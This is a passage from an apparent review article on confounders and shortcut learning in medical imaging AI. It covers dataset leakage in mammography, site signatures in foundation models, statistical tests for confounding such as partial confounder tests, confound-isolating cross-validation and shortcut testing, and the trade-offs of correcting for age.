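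A related test is to hide part of the input. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers covered different parts of medical images and found that networks could rely on irrelevant regions. The AUCs gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays but none for glaucoma, an eye disease, although a network can still use the wrong feature within the right part of the eye. Language models can also succeed using only a fragment of the input, as BERT did when it chose arguments by relying on the word "not".

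### Mammograms and file sizes

In some public collections of mammograms, a program can predict the diagnosis without using the image's pixels. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) found this while preparing to compare quantum and classical machine learning, and reported it in *Label leakage through file headers*. In their copy of a data set from King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, a simple classifier using only each image's dimensions separated suspicious mammograms from normal ones with an AUC of 1.0000, because no suspicious image had the same dimensions as a normal one. On a public copy of the data, the average AUC was 0.979.

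Resizing every image to the same dimensions did not solve the problem. Four simple measures of sharpness and contrast still gave an AUC of 0.86 in the researchers' copy and 0.85 in the public one. The researchers suspect that the two groups of images were exported or cropped differently, which would leave traces that resizing cannot remove. Without this check, they would have expected every model in their comparison to score close to 1.

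Toufah and colleagues found a different problem in the Chinese Mammography Database, which has two parts. Cancer accounts for 50.9% of cases in the first part and 98.4% in the second, so the part alone predicts cancer with an AUC of 0.775. Using only the first part removes that clue, but patient numbers within it predict cancer with an AUC of 0.993, because long runs of consecutive patients have the same diagnosis. A network that sees only the image cannot read the patient number, but it could exploit the order if the images also changed along the list, for example because the hospital replaced a machine. Toufah and colleagues did not test this.

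These are flaws in data sets, and they don't prove that any particular published model used them. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested how combining such collections affects a model. They started with mammograms from a Canadian screening programme, where suspicious cases are rare, and added cancer cases from the Chinese database and an American one. All the normal images came from Canada.

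Adding the Chinese cases lowered the AUC on Canadian test images from 0.737 to 0.644. Adding the American cases instead lowered it to 0.640, and adding both lowered it to 0.620. At a fixed threshold, the share of suspicious images that the model caught fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%. The researchers had processed all the images identically, but a classifier could tell the three sources apart with an AUC of 0.9998. They concluded that the added cases had pushed the model towards detecting the source of an image instead of disease.

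Their own results give some reason to doubt this explanation. They also tested the models on sets that included cancers from the added sources, while the normal images remained Canadian. A model that relied on the source should have done very well on these sets, but the AUCs were only about 0.65. The added cancers also differed from the Canadian cases in other ways, since many were more obvious than those found in screening. The study shows that mixing the sources did harm and that the source was easy to detect, but not that the harm came from models detecting the source.

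### Have larger pretrained models reduced the problem?

The Canadian experiment used an encoder that other researchers had already trained on mammograms, and fitted only a final layer. Many medical models are now built this way, often on foundation models, which are large networks trained once on a broad collection of data and reused for many tasks. Such training could make signs of disease easier to use, but it does not by itself remove signs of which hospital the data came from. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in a pretrained model's features can spread to many of the tasks that reuse them.

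Pathology foundation models analyse microscope images of tissue. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so the images contain traces of the medical centre they came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a robustness index, calculated from the 50 images whose learned features are most similar to those of a given image. An index above one means that similarity depends more on cancer type than on medical centre. Of the models tested, only Virchow2 scored above one. All the models represented the medical centre to a large extent, and their features clustered more clearly by centre than by tissue or cancer type.

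The differences between models suggest that progress is possible, but researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* describes fine-tuning ten such models and evaluating them on a benchmark with images from 34 medical centres.

Brain-scan models have similar difficulties. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) attributes their failures on other data sets to features that represent image content in dataset-specific ways. Pretraining need not be the cause. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) compares pretrained models with an untrained network and with the raw scans, and reports that the site can be identified before pretraining. This is plausible because even a network with random weights passes on much of the information in its input. Sites differ in the people they recruited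 as well as in their scanners, so some of this information may be biological.

Features that reveal the hospital can confound a prediction if the hospital also predicts the outcome in the training data, as at Mount Sinai and NIH. Otherwise, they would not help the final layer predict the outcome. *RoentMod* (2026) provides more direct evidence of confounding, using a tool that adds signs of a single disease to normal chest X-rays. Existing models, including foundation models, then gave higher scores to other diseases as well. The models may have learned which diseases tend to occur together, although the edits could also have added unintended signs.

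Larger pretrained models have not solved the problem of confounding, and because they are reused, one confounded set of features can cause harm in several models. The evidence is weaker on whether they rely on confounders more or less than earlier networks did, because testing what their features contain does not measure how a finished diagnostic model uses those features.

### How the confounders came to light

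Most of the failing models scored well on ordinary test data, and the confounders were often ones nobody had thought to record or check, such as inverted colours or file size. Testing on an outside data set exposed the problem in the pneumonia and Covid-19 networks. In other cases, researchers had to look for it deliberately, by matching patients or by predicting something absurd. Venugopalan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues examined models that performed well in two biomedical projects, and only close examination revealed that one was affected by systematic errors in how the data were produced and the other by a signal unrelated to the task.

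Testing on an outside data set can miss a confounder if both data sets share it. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at both the original hospitals and new ones. If either is related to Covid-19 in both places, a network can use it and still pass the outside test. Trying to correct for a confounder can also introduce confounding. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) use their own speech-based model to show that regressing out a confounder can add information about it.

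These cases do not show how common the problem is, because researchers had to catch them and choose to publish them. Many models never undergo a suitable test. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review, found that only nine studies, or 27%, tested their models on independent data, and eight of those used the same second data set. Models tested on outside data consistently had lower AUCs. But scores can also fall because the new patients are harder to diagnose or doctors label them differently, so counting such drops would not give the share of models that rely on a confounder.

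## How can a researcher find out whether a confounder drives the predictions?

### Predicting the outcome from the confounder alone

The easiest test is to predict the outcome from the suspected confounder alone and compare the accuracy with the network's, as Zech and colleagues did when they ranked patients by hospital.

*Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* (Raimondo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) predicted seven sleep traits, such as insomnia and snoring, from 4,677 brain measurements for each of 28,088 members of the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, was 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Models given only demographic variables, such as age and sex, did about as well.

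A variant is to regress the confounder out of the outcome and see how much the network can still predict. *Reliability and predictability of phenotype information from functional connectivity* (Dafflon, Moraczewski and colleagues, 2024) predicted grip strength from functional connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. Predicted and true strength correlated at 0.6, but regressing age and sex out of the strength scores reduced the correlation to 0.1. Most of the accuracy therefore came from information about age and sex, probably mainly sex, since the participants were young adults of similar ages.

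If the confounder alone predicts the outcome as well as the network does, the network may have learned only the confounder. But equal accuracy doesn't prove this, because two predictors can have the same accuracy while being right about different people.

### Testing at an unseen site

If the suspected confounder is a category, such as the hospital, the researcher can train the network on data from some hospitals and test it on data from another. Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend this because the network cannot have learned how common a disease is at a hospital that was not in its training data. They add that the data may need resampling if hospitals differ in their share of patients.

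Like any outside test, this can miss a confounder that the hospitals share. *DeepRepViz* (Rane, Kim and colleagues) describes an earlier study in which most people with Alzheimer's disease had been scanned at a magnetic field strength of 3 tesla and most controls at 1.5 tesla. The network labeled everyone with a 3-tesla scan as high-risk. Testing it at a new hospital that also sends its dementia patients to the stronger scanner would not reveal this mistake.

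### Decoding the confounder from the learned features

Researchers can also freeze the network's backbone and train a simple model, called a probe, to predict the confounder from the learned features. Zhao and colleagues used this method to recover age from the features of their HIV network.

A probe needs controls. Running it on an untrained network and on the raw input shows how much of a result comes from training. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* reports such tests on brain scans of 546 people at six sites, with scores on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe identified the site with a score of 0.948 from the features of a network pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, and 0.956 from those of the same network with random weights. Without any network, the probe scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for sex on scans shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points.

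Some researchers plot the features in two dimensions and look for clusters. *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer's disease dementia assessment* reports no obvious clusters by scanner manufacturer in such plots. This is weak evidence, since a two-dimensional plot can hide information that a probe would find. More reassuringly, the paper also reports that diagnosis and manufacturer were almost unrelated in the data, with a mutual information score of 0.010, where 0 means no relationship.

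### Why decoding a confounder does not prove that the model uses it

A network's last layer usually multiplies each learned feature by a weight and adds up the results. If one feature encodes the scanner but has a weight of zero, a probe can identify the scanner from it perfectly, but changing that feature would not change the prediction.

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) tests whether a model uses a confounder by comparing the weights of the model's last layer with those of a probe for the confounder. Each set of weights defines a direction in feature space. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular.

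The researchers trained a network to recognise which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. A probe could identify the scanner from the network's features with an AUC of 0.914, but the directions for scanner and body part were close to perpendicular. The researchers then discarded images until most pictures of each body part came from a single scanner, and trained new networks. The directions became more aligned, although the scanner was about as easy to predict as before. A researcher who measured only the probe's performance would have missed the change.

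Rane and colleagues combine encoding and alignment in one number, the Con-score:

Con(Z) = R² · |cos θ|

- R² measures how well a linear probe predicts the variable Z from the features before the last layer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).
- θ is the angle between the probe's weights and the last layer's weights.

The score is high only if the features contain the variable and the last layer combines them much as one would to predict that variable. The tool DeepRepViz calculates the score for every variable recorded in a study and displays the features in three dimensions, so researchers can search for confounders they had not suspected. In eight artificial data sets, the score was highest when the same boundary separated the classes of the outcome and those of the confounder.

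They then trained networks on brain scans of 12,000 UK Biobank participants and scored eight variables for each of three tasks. When the task was to recognise chronic alcohol users, sex had the highest score, 0.35, and most of the people the network labelled heavy drinkers were men. The network explained only 2.6% of the variation in alcohol use. For the time taken to complete a cognitive test, age scored highest, at 0.3.

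When the task was to predict sex, total brain volume scored 0.18 and the other seven variables were not encoded. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot distinguish a confounder from a mediator, a variable on the path from the input to the outcome.

They also call a high score a necessary condition for confounding, which is too strong. Suppose one feature equals the confounder and another equals the confounder plus noise. The best linear probe uses only the first feature. If the last layer uses only the second, the two directions are perpendicular and the Con-score is 0, but the predictions still follow the confounder closely because the two features are correlated.

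### Testing the predictions themselves

The partial confounder test (Spisak, 2022, *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*) uses each person's true outcome, prediction and confounder value, so it needs no access to the network's features.

Simply correlating the predictions with the confounder would be misleading. If a disease is more common in older people, even a perfect model's predictions correlate with age. Spisak instead tests whether predictions and confounder are related among people with the same outcome. The null hypothesis is that they are not:

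Ŷ ⊥ Z | Y

Here Ŷ is the prediction, ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given".

To carry out the test, the researcher first estimates how the confounder depends on the outcome, allowing for a curved relationship, and then shuffles the confounder values among people many times, favouring swaps that fit this relationship. In the shuffled data, the confounder is still related to the outcome, but it is related to the predictions only through the outcome. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the confounder explains at least as much of the variation in the predictions as it does in the real data.

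In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 people, when a confounder contributed about 4% of the variance of the predictions, the test detected it at least 94% of the time. With 100 people, the confounder had to contribute about 12% for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time.

Spisak applied the test to a model that predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from the functional connectivity of 999 people. The project phase in which a person was scanned explained 3.2% of the variance in true scores but 7.1% of the variance in predictions, and the bias was significant (p < 0.0001). Few researchers would have thought of the scan date as a confounder.

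The bias was larger in a model that predicted autism in 866 people. The imaging centre explained 1.9% of the variation in diagnosis and 16.9% of the variation in predictions. Spisak then corrected the features with ComBat, a standard method for removing differences between sites, but the test still detected some bias (p = 0.009). Researchers can therefore also use the test to check whether a correction has worked.

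The full confounder test, a companion to the partial test, examines whether the predictions are related to the outcome among people with the same value of the confounder. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* explains that a small p-value in the partial test means that the confounder influences the predictions, whereas a small p-value in the full test means that the confounder does not explain them entirely.

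Every test of this kind needs assumptions, and Spisak's test relies on a reasonable estimate of how the confounder depends on the outcome. With a large sample, it can also detect a bias too small to matter.

The partial test can miss omitted variable bias altogether. In the earlier worked example, the input was X = Z + U, the outcome was Y = X + Z + noise, and a model that received only X learned a slope of 1.5 instead of the correct 1. Multiplying predictions by 1.5 does not change their correlation with Z, so the test gives both models the same p-value. If the noise has variance 1, the covariance of X and Z among cases with the same Y is:

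Cov(X, Z) − Cov(X, Y) · Cov(Z, Y) / Var(Y) = 1 − (3 × 2)/6 = 0

Because all the variables are normal, X and Z are then independent given Y, and the biased model satisfies the null hypothesis exactly. Without noise, Var(Y) is 5 and the result is −0.2, so with enough data the test would reject both the biased model and the correct one. The test measures whether a model's predictions vary with the confounder when the outcome is held fixed, not whether the model has estimated the direct effect of the input.

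### Confound-isolating cross-validation

A more direct approach is to test the model on people among whom the confounder and the outcome are unrelated, such as the age-matched subset in the HIV study. *Deep learning identifies morphological determinants of sex differences in the pre-adolescent brain* describes a network that recognised children's sex from brain scans with 89.6% accuracy. Boys tend to have larger heads, but the network was still 87.3% accurate on 2,464 boys and 2,464 girls matched on head size, so head size cannot explain most of the result.

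Matching is harder when both the outcome and the confounder are continuous, like intelligence and age. Chyzhyk and colleagues developed confound-isolating cross-validation for this case. Ordinary cross-validation splits the data into parts and uses each in turn as the test set. Their method builds each test set as follows:

1. Start with all participants, and estimate how common each combination of outcome and confounder is.
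2. Divide this by how common the combination would be if the two were independent. If intelligence declines with age, the ratio is high for young people with high scores and old people with low scores.
3. Discard four participants at random, giving those with a high ratio a greater chance of selection.
4. Repeat until one fifth of the participants remain. They form the test set.
5. Train the model on everyone who was discarded, and measure its error on the test set.
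6. Repeat the whole procedure with new random choices, and average the errors.

The training set remains confounded, so the model can learn the confounder. But the confounder doesn't help it predict on the test set, so if the model still does better than chance there, it must have learned something else.

In a British sample of 608 people, the correlation between fluid intelligence and age was −0.67 at the start, −0.17 after the procedure removed half of the participants, and close to zero in the final test set. If the outcome and confounder are too strongly related, the procedure may select the same people for every test set, so Chyzhyk and colleagues measured the overlap between test sets. The test sets shared 27% to 36% of their members, compared with an average of 20% for two random fifths of a sample.

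#### The simulations

Chyzhyk and colleagues compared five procedures:

- no correction
- regressing the confounder out of the training and test data together
- regressing it out with a correction estimated on the training data only
- confound-isolating cross-validation
- predicting the outcome from the confounder alone

They first used simulated data with 100 features and either 100 or 1,000 cases, in which they knew the right answer.

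In the first simulation, the features contained only the confounder and noise, so controlling for the confounder should have left no predictive power. None remained with confound-isolating cross-validation or joint regressing out. Regressing out using only the training data left slight predictive power, which was not significant.

In the second simulation, the features also contained direct information about the outcome. Joint regressing out removed this information too, so there wrongly appeared to be no signal, while the isolating test and the training-only version detected it. The third simulation had a weaker confounder and gave similar results, except that the confounder alone no longer predicted the outcome well. Chyzhyk and colleagues concluded that neither joint regressing out nor prediction from the confounder alone can be trusted.

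#### The real data

They then applied the five procedures to four prediction tasks. Two used functional connectivity from CamCAN, a British study of people aged 18 to 88, and one used connectivity from 9,302 UK Biobank participants. The fourth predicted the income of 8,556 UK Biobank participants from social and mental health data, with education as the confounder. The table gives each model's average error and, in brackets, the chance-level error, which the researchers measured by shuffling the outcomes.

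| Procedure | Age, with head motion as confounder (CamCAN) | Fluid intelligence, with age as confounder (CamCAN) | Age, with head motion as confounder (UK Biobank) | Income, with education as confounder (UK Biobank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.17 (16.00) | 4.10 (6.05) | 4.82 (6.95) | 0.79 (0.93) |
| Regressing out, all data together | 6.76 (16.24) | 4.08 (5.70) | 4.95 (6.92) | 0.79 (0.93) |
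| Regressing out, training data only | 9.30 (15.79) | 5.59 (6.04) | 8.23 (7.12) | 0.77 (0.93) |
| Confound-isolating test | 6.49 (15.21) | 4.31 (4.60) | 5.08 (7.26) | 0.85 (0.94) |
| Confounder alone | 13.74 (15.22) | 4.03 (5.70) | 6.24 (6.29) | 0.87 (0.93) |

The procedures use different test sets, so researchers should compare each error with chance rather than with the other errors. For fluid intelligence, the error was 4.10 without correction and 4.31 in the isolating test. Chance on the isolating test sets was 4.60, so most of the model's advantage over chance had disappeared, and what remained was not significant (p = 0.06). Age alone predicted intelligence slightly better than the brain data did. Chyzhyk and colleagues conclude that the whole prediction came through age. This is the most likely explanation, but with only about 120 people in each test set, the study could have missed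 a small real signal.

The CamCAN model that predicted age kept nearly all of its advantage in the isolating test, so it was not just measuring head motion. In the UK Biobank, the isolating test also showed a real signal, with an error of 5.08 against 7.26 for chance. Regressing out motion using only the training data made the same prediction worse than chance, at 8.23 against 7.12. The researchers attribute this to removing information that motion and age share. This explanation is somewhat puzzling, since motion alone hardly predicted age in this sample.

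The procedures gave different results for income. Regressing out education slightly improved the prediction, which can happen when the correction adds information about the confounder instead of removing it. In the isolating test, predictions were no better than chance, but their error varied between test sets about ten times as much as the uncorrected model's. Chyzhyk and colleagues think that education, mental health and social circumstances probably all contribute to the prediction and are hard to separate.

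The isolating test evaluates a confounded model without repairing it. Its proponents recommend it for learning whether a scan adds anything to a simpler measurement. They recommend regressing out the confounder when it is an accident of measurement, such as a scanner used mostly for patients. The isolating test is harder to run with several confounders because it needs a much larger sample, so they suggest running it on the most influential one.

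### Shortcut testing

The test that needs the most compute involves training many versions of a network. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly networks encoded a patient's age and observed how the networks' errors changed.

They began with a network that detected effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. A probe estimated age from the network's features with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained to estimate age. The effusion network's error rates also varied with age, but this could have had other causes, such as the disease looking different in older people.

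The researchers added a second output that predicted age from the same features. During training, they multiplied the gradient from this output by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushed the backbone to encode age more strongly, and a negative one to encode it less. They trained 125 networks, five with each of 25 factors. For each network, they measured how well a probe could estimate age and how much the error rates changed with patients' age. If the two measures are systematically related, the encoding of age contributes to the unequal errors.

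They repeated this after discarding some X-rays to widen or remove the age gap between people with and without effusion. They also tested a network that recognised acne in skin photographs. A negative correlation in the table means that networks that encoded age less had more equal error rates.

| Training data | Average age gap between people with and without the condition | Rank correlation | p-value |
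|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, wider age gap | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | Close to 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

Brown and colleagues also provide strong evidence that encoding a confounder is different from using it to make predictions. They compared networks that detect effusion and whose features revealed age about equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on data with the wider gap.

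For acne, they conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be the main cause of the unequal errors, even though age was strongly related to acne and the model strongly encoded age. This conclusion is less secure than the effusion results because the correlation was only slightly weaker than the one they counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data.

In another experiment, networks that detected an enlarged heart had more unequal error rates when they encoded patients' self-reported race more strongly. Some of the alternative networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the test can also produce a better model. However, it detects whether a shortcut is present without measuring the size of its effect. It also requires retraining, so its result applies to a training method rather than to a finished network that someone else supplies.

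### Confounders that nobody recorded

Nearly all of these tests need a value of the confounder for each person. Chyzhyk and colleagues say their method does not help if the confounder has not been identified. The main exception is testing on data from elsewhere, because a drop in accuracy can reveal a problem even if no one has identified its cause.

A researcher can often recover variables that nobody thought to include. For example, image files may preserve the camera model, compression settings or date. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that widely used image networks encode how a picture was taken and processed, sometimes strongly enough to overshadow its content. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) suggests that networks learn these traces because they correlate with the labels in the pretraining data. A researcher can extract such details and check them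 all with DeepRepViz or the partial confounder test.

If the original records are too sparse, researchers can test a finished model on a different group of people they know more about. Spisak trained an autism model on data from New York University, then tested it on data from the University of Utah, which allowed fluid intelligence to be included as an additional possible confounder. This method works only for confounders that operate in both groups.

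A researcher can also use heat maps to see what the network responds to, like those that highlighted the children's shoulders in the Covid-19 data. But *Confounder-Aware Visualization of ConvNets* (2019) warns that a map can mix regions affected by the disease with regions tied to a confounder, and someone still has to tell them apart.

Generative models, which produce images, can make confounders easier to recognise. *Reconstruction of patient-specific confounders in AI-based radiologic image interpretation using generative pretraining* introduces DiffChest, which classifies chest X-rays and visualises, for each patient, features that may have misled it. Readers who examined its explanations agreed closely on which treatment-related confounders were present, with an agreement score of at least 0.8 out of 1. This kind of tool is best suited to visible objects, such as a tube that doctors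 insert after diagnosing a disease. It would probably help less with a faint scanner trace spread over the whole image.

Researchers have also started using language models to suggest missing variables. In *VIGOR+* (2025), a language model proposes an unrecorded confounder and generates values for it, which the researchers compare with a hidden variable that another model has inferred from the data. They built the method to estimate causal effects, not to test a predictor. A close match would not prove that the proposed variable is real, since many variables could fit the same pattern, so the suggestion is more useful as a guide to what to measure next.

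## When is part of a confounder's influence real signal?

If age-related brain changes raise the risk of dementia, removing everything related to age from a scan-based prediction also removes useful information about the patient.

### Direct, mediated and residual effects

Pfeuffer and colleagues split the direct effect of the input, f<sub>X</sub>(X) in their additive model, into two parts:

- The mediated part is E[f<sub>X</sub>(X) | Z], the average effect of the scan among people of the same age.
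- The residual effect is f<sub>X</sub>(X) − E[f<sub>X</sub>(X) | Z], the difference between the effect of a person's own scan and that average.

Suppose a 75-year-old's scan adds 12 percentage points to the expected risk of dementia, compared with the population average, and the scans of 75-year-olds add 9 points on average. The mediated part is then 9 points and the residual effect is the other 3. If being 75 adds another 4 points for reasons the scan does not show, the direct effect of age is 4 points and its total effect is 13 (9 + 4).

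The residual effect depends on a person's age as well as the scan. Suppose a 55-year-old has an identical scan, and scans at that age lower the risk by 5 points on average. The residual effect is then 17 points, compared with 3 for the 75-year-old.

The formula measures only how much of the scan's effect age can predict, although the word "mediated" suggests causation. If a clinic happened to recruit older patients and younger controls, the older participants' scans would show more disease, and the mediated effect would include this difference. Pfeuffer and colleagues note that a causal interpretation needs further assumptions, such as that age affects the scan and that there is no unmeasured confounding.

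### What decorrelation removes

Pfeuffer and colleagues call a score decorrelated from age if its average is the same at every age. Let g be such a score, centred so that this average is zero. Let M be the mediated part and R the residual effect, so that f<sub>X</sub>(X) = M + R. They proved that:

E[(g − f<sub>X</sub>(X))²] = E[(g − R)²] + E[M²]

Every decorrelated score is therefore at least as close to the residual effect as to the full effect of the input. Even the best one differs from the full effect by E[M²], regardless of the method used.

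We start the proof by writing the error g − f<sub>X</sub>(X) as (g − R) − M. Among people of the same age, g and R both average zero, so g − R does too, while M is the same for everyone. The product of g − R and M therefore averages zero at every age. When we square the error and average it, this product drops out and only the averages of (g − R)² and M² remain.

A similar argument shows that R is the decorrelated score that predicts the outcome best. Apart from a constant and noise, the outcome is R plus the total effect of age, and a decorrelated score cannot explain any of that effect.

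The result holds only if the average score is the same at every age, which is stricter than having no linear correlation with age. A method that removes only linear correlation may leave a nonlinear part of the mediated effect in place.

The model also assumes that a given scan adds the same amount to the expected outcome at every age. This may be false for dementia, since the same shrinkage could be a stronger sign of disease at 55 than at 85. The scan's effect would then depend on age, so there would be no single effect to divide. Pfeuffer and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.

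Research on removing concepts from learned features has found similar limits. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that no method can erase a concept while perfectly preserving information related to it, although little is lost when the relationship is weak. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) developed a linear method that preserves the features' covariance with the outcome. But they also proved that any two linear methods that remove the same directions from the features lead to identical predictions after the last layer is refitted without a penalty on its weights, so a gentler method saves no signal in that case.

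### The worked example under each correction

In the earlier example, X = Z + U and Y = X + Z + noise. A model that received only X learned 1.5X instead of the direct effect, X. That direct effect is the sum of a mediated part, E[X | Z] = Z, and a residual effect, X − Z = U.

**Regressing Z out of the input** leaves U. A model that predicts Y from U learns the correct slope of 1 but loses half of the variation in the true effect X, because X has a variance of 2 and U has a variance of 1.

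**Regressing Z out of the finished prediction**, 1.5X, means subtracting its average among people with the same Z, which is 1.5Z. This leaves 1.5U. The new score is unrelated to Z, but its slope on U is still 1.5. The model partly treated high values of U as high values of Z, and the correction does not undo that error.

Adversarial training aims for a score that does not depend on the confounder Z, by training a second network to recover Z and the first to prevent this. If the score is computed from X alone, this requirement removes all of the predictive signal. A score cX averages cZ among people with the same Z, so c must be zero. Nonlinear functions of X fail too, because with these normal distributions only a constant has the same average at every value of Z. A real scan contains many measurements, so a network may be able to keep some that are unrelated to age.

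When Z is added as a control variable, the model estimates the effects of X and Z together and returns X with slope 1, including the mediated part. A researcher who wants the residual effect can then subtract Z to get U without bias.

The table compares each score with the two possible targets.

| Correction | Score | Average squared distance from the full effect, X | Average squared distance from the residual effect, U |
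|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5X | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Z regressed out of the input | U | 1 | 0 |
| Z regressed out of the prediction | 1.5U | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Score from X alone, unrelated to Z | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Z as a control variable | X | 0 | 1 |

For the three decorrelated scores, the two distances differ by 1, the variance of the mediated part. All three are further from the full effect than the uncorrected score is, but this depends on the strength of the confounding. If the direct effect of Z were twice as strong, the uncorrected score would be 2X, with a squared distance of 2, and U would be closer.

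Pfeuffer and colleagues describe an exception for confounders that the image reveals completely, such as a pen mark beside a skin lesion. Both adversarial training and regressing the mark out of the prediction can then recover the residual effect exactly. But even this may remove real signal, because doctors mark lesions that look dangerous. Forcing marked and unmarked lesions to have the same average score discards some of the evidence in the lesions themselves.

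### Diagnosis and prognosis

Researchers have studied the drawbacks of removing age's influence most directly in cognitive tests, where clinicians often compare a person's score with those of healthy people of similar age and education. *Mild cognitive impairment and neuropsychological examination* reports that current diagnostic systems require these comparisons for mild cognitive impairment, a decline that can precede dementia, and that several studies support their use.

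Hessler, Tucha and colleagues (2014), in *Age-Correction of Test Scores Reduces the Validity of Mild Cognitive Impairment*, tested how well corrected and uncorrected scores predict dementia. They followed 537 people aged 65 and over whom they had recruited in Munich hospitals, and 82 developed dementia within three years. The AUCs were lower with age-corrected scores at every follow-up:

| Score | One year | Two years | Three years |
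|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Corrected for age | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Corrected for education | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The three-year figures are imprecise because only 16 new cases appeared at that follow-up. Hessler and colleagues explain why age norms miss more cases among the oldest people. For example, a cut-off two standard deviations below the average for a person's age group flags about 2.3% of people in every group, even though the risk of dementia rises steeply with age.

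A correction can also help, depending on how age is related to the disease. In *Should Cognitive Screening Tests Be Corrected for Age and Education?*, Piccininni, Rohmann and colleagues (2022) assume that impairment, age and education all affect the test score. If age and education also affect the risk of impairment, correcting the score removes information about that risk. Otherwise, their effect on the score is only noise, and removing it improves the test. Using estimates from 198 people aged 60 or over, Piccininni and colleagues calculated that correction would lower the AUC by 0.017.

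Real test scores show losses of a similar size. Venkatachalapathy and Smith (2025) examined two widely used cognitive tests in *Does Demographic Normalisation Improve the Accuracy of the MoCA and the MMSE*. Correcting for demographic variables lowered the AUC for mild cognitive impairment by 0.007 to 0.015 in seven of eight comparisons. For early dementia, correction significantly lowered the AUC in three of eight comparisons and raised it in the other five, though not always significantly.

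These studies show that age-related information helps prediction, but not that all of it belongs to the mediated part. A raw score used alone can also benefit from omitted variable bias, because it stands in for age. Using the raw score together with the person's age avoids relying on this bias. In Hessler and colleagues' data, this combination fitted better than the age-corrected score plus age, probably because the test's norms convert results into a few coarse points. A simple linear correction would lose no information once age was added back.

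Which score is better also depends on what counts as a problem. Piccininni and colleagues contrast the view that some decline is normal at a given age with the view that doctors should detect any loss of function and consider treating it. On the first view, an age-corrected score is a sensible measure of unusual decline, even if it predicts dementia less well.

### Questions about what lies beyond age

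Some researchers want to know what a disease or treatment does to the brain apart from ageing. *Impact of Weight Loss on Brain Age* (2021) studied brain health after weight-loss surgery by estimating people's ages from their brain scans and subtracting their actual ages. This difference correlates with actual age, so the researchers regressed age out of it. The correction suits their question of whether a brain looks old or young for its owner's age.

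Researchers who want to map the effects of Alzheimer's disease also need to account for age. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) describes a model that still classified 87.4% of people correctly when the researchers left age out, but its map of the disease's effects mostly showed ageing. With age included, the map highlighted shrinkage of the hippocampus, a region needed for memory. Here the scan is the outcome and the disease is the explanation, so age is a confounder in much the same sense as in epidemiology.

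The same problem arises when researchers label the features inside a pretrained network. *GeoSAE* (2026) reports that nearly every feature of a brain-scan model appears related to Alzheimer's disease unless the analysis corrects for age. The researchers used partial correlations, which measure the association that remains after accounting for age. For example, suppose a feature correlates with age at 0.6, the diagnosis correlates with age at 0.5, and the feature correlates with the diagnosis at 0.3. Since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, age accounts for the whole association between the feature and the diagnosis, and the partial correlation is zero.

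Even when it is right to correct for age, a careless correction can also remove the effects of disease. Suppose all controls are 65 and all patients are 75. Regressing age out of the whole sample then removes every average difference between the groups, including the damage done by the disease. *The Effect of Age Correction on Multivariate Classification in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a way to avoid this by estimating the effect of age only in healthy controls and then subtracting it from everyone's measurements.

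*Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) uses the whole training set instead. Its method predicts each learned feature from both the outcome and the confounder, then subtracts only the confounder's contribution. It needs the outcome to estimate these contributions in training, but not to correct a new person's features. It is designed for cases where the outcome causes the input, as when a disease changes the brain. It also assumes the confounder affects the features the same way in new data.

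### Fairness

Fairness may also require removing the mediated part, even if it predicts the outcome. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) say that equal rates of positive predictions across groups may be desirable when distributing scarce resources or prioritising patients. They argue against this goal when the task is to detect a disease that is more common in one group. A breast cancer classifier that flagged men as often as women would make many mistakes.

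If a classifier predicts a disease at the same rate in two groups, its error rates in those groups must add up to at least the difference in how common the disease is. For example, if 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease, the two error rates must total at least 20 percentage points.

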